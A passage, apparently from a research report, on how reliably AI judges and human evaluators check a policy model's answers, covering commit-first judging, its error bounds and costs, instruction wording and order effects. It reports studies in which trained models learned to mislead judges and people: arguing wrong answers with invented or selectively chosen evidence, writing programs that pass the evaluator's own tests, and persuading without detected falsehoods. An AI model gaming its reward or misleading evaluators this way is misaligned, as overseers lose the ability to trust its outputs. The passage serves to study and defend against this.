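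Zhou also proves that other voting rules have the same weakness if all the judges respond to one quality, how plausible an answer looks. Making an answer look more plausible then raises its chance of passing under any rule where an extra vote in favour cannot hurt it. The proof does not cover judges that look for different things. A large panel did help in the picture game with 30 listeners, because the listeners disagreed about nonsense messages.

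### Making the judge answer first

The judge in the main experiment could solve 93% of the problems by itself, yet it accepted most wrong solutions to them. Zhou told it to work out the answer independently and to reject the solution when in doubt, but it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers on a set of 128 questions.

In commit-first judging, the judge still sees the policy's solution but must write down its own final answer before comparing the two. It accepts the solution only if the answers match. This reduced the false-positive rate from 71.9% to 1.2%, and the judge's own answer was correct 97% of the time. With a Llama judge, this method lowered the false-positive rate to 3.5% and raised the margin from 8 points to 91.

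Zhou also tried hiding the policy's solution until the judge had answered. On the full set of 1,319 questions, the 4-billion-parameter judge then accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. This made it far more reliable than the 14-billion-parameter judge was without this procedure.

There is a simple limit on how many wrong answers such a judge can accept. Let *t* be the true answer, *a* the policy's wrong answer and *s* the judge's own answer. The judge accepts *a* only if *s* = *a*, and since *a* is wrong, *s* must then be wrong too. Therefore

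false-positive rate = Pr(*s* = *a*) ≤ Pr(*s* ≠ *t*) = 1 − solving accuracy

A judge that solves 93% of problems can accept at most 7% of wrong answers, and one that solves 30% can accept at most 70%. These limits use the judge's accuracy on all problems, but strictly they should use its accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong, which may be harder than average. If the policy gets 80% of problems wrong and the judge's errors are all on those problems, the first judge's limit rises from 7% to 8.75%.

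The formula also assumes that seeing the policy's solution does not affect the judge's answer. If the judge copied the solution's answer as its own, it would accept every solution. Hiding the solution prevents such copying. The recomputing judge probably did something like copying, or never compared the answers, since its 71.9% is about ten times the limit for a judge that solves 93% of the problems.

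Zhou attributes the improvement to the judge's independence from the solution, but the judge may also have done better because it could write more. In the experiment with a Gemma policy, the independent solver could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge had only 256. Chen and colleagues likewise found that longer reasoning before the verdict made judges less likely to favour their own wrong answers. Longer reasoning is not enough by itself, though, because policies also learned to mislead the reasoning judges that Liu and colleagues trained on chatbot requests.

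### What commit-first judging costs

A judge that accepts only answers matching its own also rejects correct answers to problems it cannot solve. The table shows this for 1,000 answers, 200 of them correct, assuming that the judge solves problems equally accurately whether the policy is right or wrong.

| | Judge solves 93% | Judge solves 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Most wrong answers it can accept | 56 of 800 | 560 of 800 |
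| Wrong answers accepted if a tenth of its errors match the policy's | about 6 of 800 | 56 of 800 |
| Correct answers accepted | 186 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Correct answers rejected | 14 of 200 | 140 of 200 |

The weaker judge reaches the limit of 560 only if it makes the same mistake as the policy every time it is wrong. If the two usually make different mistakes, the judge accepts few wrong answers but still rejects 70% of the correct ones, and only about half of the answers it accepts are right.

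This is a serious drawback, because developers most need help when the policy can solve problems that the judge can't. The policy would earn nothing for solving such a problem and would be rewarded for repeating the judge's mistake. The judge's answers would become an imperfect answer key, which a developer whose judge solves 93% of the problems could use directly. In the main experiment of Kenton and colleagues (2026), the policy overtook its judge, so a matching rule would have penalised some of the policy's progress.

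In Zhou's programming test, the judge could not solve the task itself. It had to sketch its own solution before assessing a program, and Zhou kept the highest-rated of 16 programs. The figures are the judge–truth gap for the chosen programs.

| Judge | Ordinary judging | Judge commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 58.8 points | 63.7 points |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 37.8 points | 22.7 points |

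The smaller judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, and committing to them made its verdicts worse. Two correct programs can look different, so the judge cannot require an exact match with its own solution. The limit derived above therefore does not strictly apply to programs, or to essays, research plans and other tasks without a single final answer.

Using independent solving as the training reward prevented the policy from fooling the judge but did not make the policy better at mathematics. In three runs with Qwen3, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while accuracy stayed roughly flat. Even training with the answer key had barely improved this policy, so the flat result is weak evidence of how well the method would teach a policy with more room to improve.

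A critic or a rebuttal is another way to help a judge that cannot solve the task, as some of the debate experiments found.

### The wording of the instructions

A judge's instructions can change its verdicts as much as its size or developer can. Zhou gave several judges the same 1,920 programs, once with strict instructions and once with more lenient ones. The table shows the judge–truth gap for the highest-rated program out of 16. A negative gap means the judge accepted fewer programs than actually worked.

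| Judge | Strict instructions | Lenient instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | −10.6 points | 72.2 points |
| Ministral 3, 8 billion | −9.4 points | 15.5 points |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 52.2 points | 63.7 points |

The programs were identical, so only the judges' standards had changed. In a related test, Llama accepted 10% of correct programs and no wrong ones under strict instructions. Under more balanced instructions, it accepted 97% of correct programs and 92% of wrong ones. It could hardly tell correct programs from wrong ones in either case, and the wording of the instructions determined whether it mostly rejected correct programs or accepted wrong ones.

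A developer who looked only at false positives would choose the strict version, but a policy trained on its verdicts would receive almost no reward, even for correct programs. Better wording can still help if the judge is capable enough, as it did in the Countdown experiment by Simonds and colleagues.

The order in which a judge sees two answers also affects its verdict. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its preference 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. These are old models, but the effect of order is easy to remove. Chen and colleagues asked for every verdict in both orders and recorded a tie if the judge's preference changed. This doubles the number of judgments and doesn't correct errors that the judge makes in both orders.

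### Human evaluators

People do not share a language model's training, so they might notice errors that models overlook. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older method that usually trains a policy against a reward model of people's preferences.

Wen and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about QuALITY stories and another to write programs. For the stories, they used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about similar questions and the other on users' general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests.

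People then judged answers written before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer about a story and could consult the text. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The table gives the share of wrong answers they accepted.

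| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The two story figures start at different levels because each trained model failed on a different set of questions. People's overall approval of the answers rose by 6 to 14 points, while accuracy barely changed.

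The trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and supported them with invented or selectively chosen evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58%, but only the untrained model's program failed the evaluator's own tests.

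The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness does not explain the result. Training on true correctness instead made the models more accurate, and people accepted far fewer of their wrong answers. As in Zhou's experiment, the cause was therefore the flawed reward, not the training itself.

No person took part in training, so the policies learned to exploit a substitute for human judgment, and the exploits then worked on people. The study does not show how well evaluators with more time or expertise would have done. However, the people who produced the answer key for the stories had no time limit, which suggests that readers who took their time could have caught many of the errors.

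Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method did little better than guessing, although a similar one had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

Current models are far more persuasive than those of 2024. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, a person or an AI system argued for a British policy position, and the researchers measured how much the listener's agreement changed on a 0–100 scale. The AI systems included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini. The researchers told them to persuade by providing information but did not train them to do so.

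Elite competitive debaters moved listeners 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, after helping to choose the topics and preparing for about eight hours. AI systems moved listeners 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to a charity, and an AI system increased their donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

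Because these positions have no answer key, the study measures whether people notice false statements rather than how often they accept wrong answers. An automated system checked the factual claims in each conversation, and listeners rated whether the speaker had lied or made things up. The share of false claims had almost no relation to these ratings (a correlation of 0.05). Across groups of speakers, the average number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

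Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they give. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to about 50 words per message and a typical human writing speed, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The restriction changed length and speed together, so the result does not show which matters more. It suggests that the word limits that restrained critics in debate training could also protect human evaluators.

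The changes in opinion mostly faded. Among listeners who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading does little to help in training, because an evaluator's verdict becomes part of the reward immediately and a later change of mind does not undo it.

### Comparing the options

Developers can combine most of these choices. For example, they can use a judge from another developer, have it commit to its own answer first, and have a person check a sample of its verdicts.

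| Evaluator choice | What it reduces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Larger or more capable judge | Some of the errors that a small judge misses | Convincing errors, unless the judge is much stronger than the policy |
| Judge from another developer | Self-preference and private codes | Mistakes that models from different developers share |
| Panel that must agree | Errors that fool only one judge | Shared blind spots, and more rejections of correct answers |
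| Judge that answers first | The influence of a plausible wrong solution | Problems the judge cannot solve, and tasks without a single final answer |
| Longer reasoning before the verdict | Hasty acceptance and some self-preference | Policies that learn to mislead the reasoning |
| Critic or rebuttal | Errors the judge would miss alone | Dishonest critics, and judges that do not check their claims |
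| Tested instructions, with options in both orders | Needless leniency or strictness, and order effects | A judge's inability to tell right from wrong |
| Human evaluator with limited time | Exploits that work only on models | Well-presented errors, false claims and large volumes of text |
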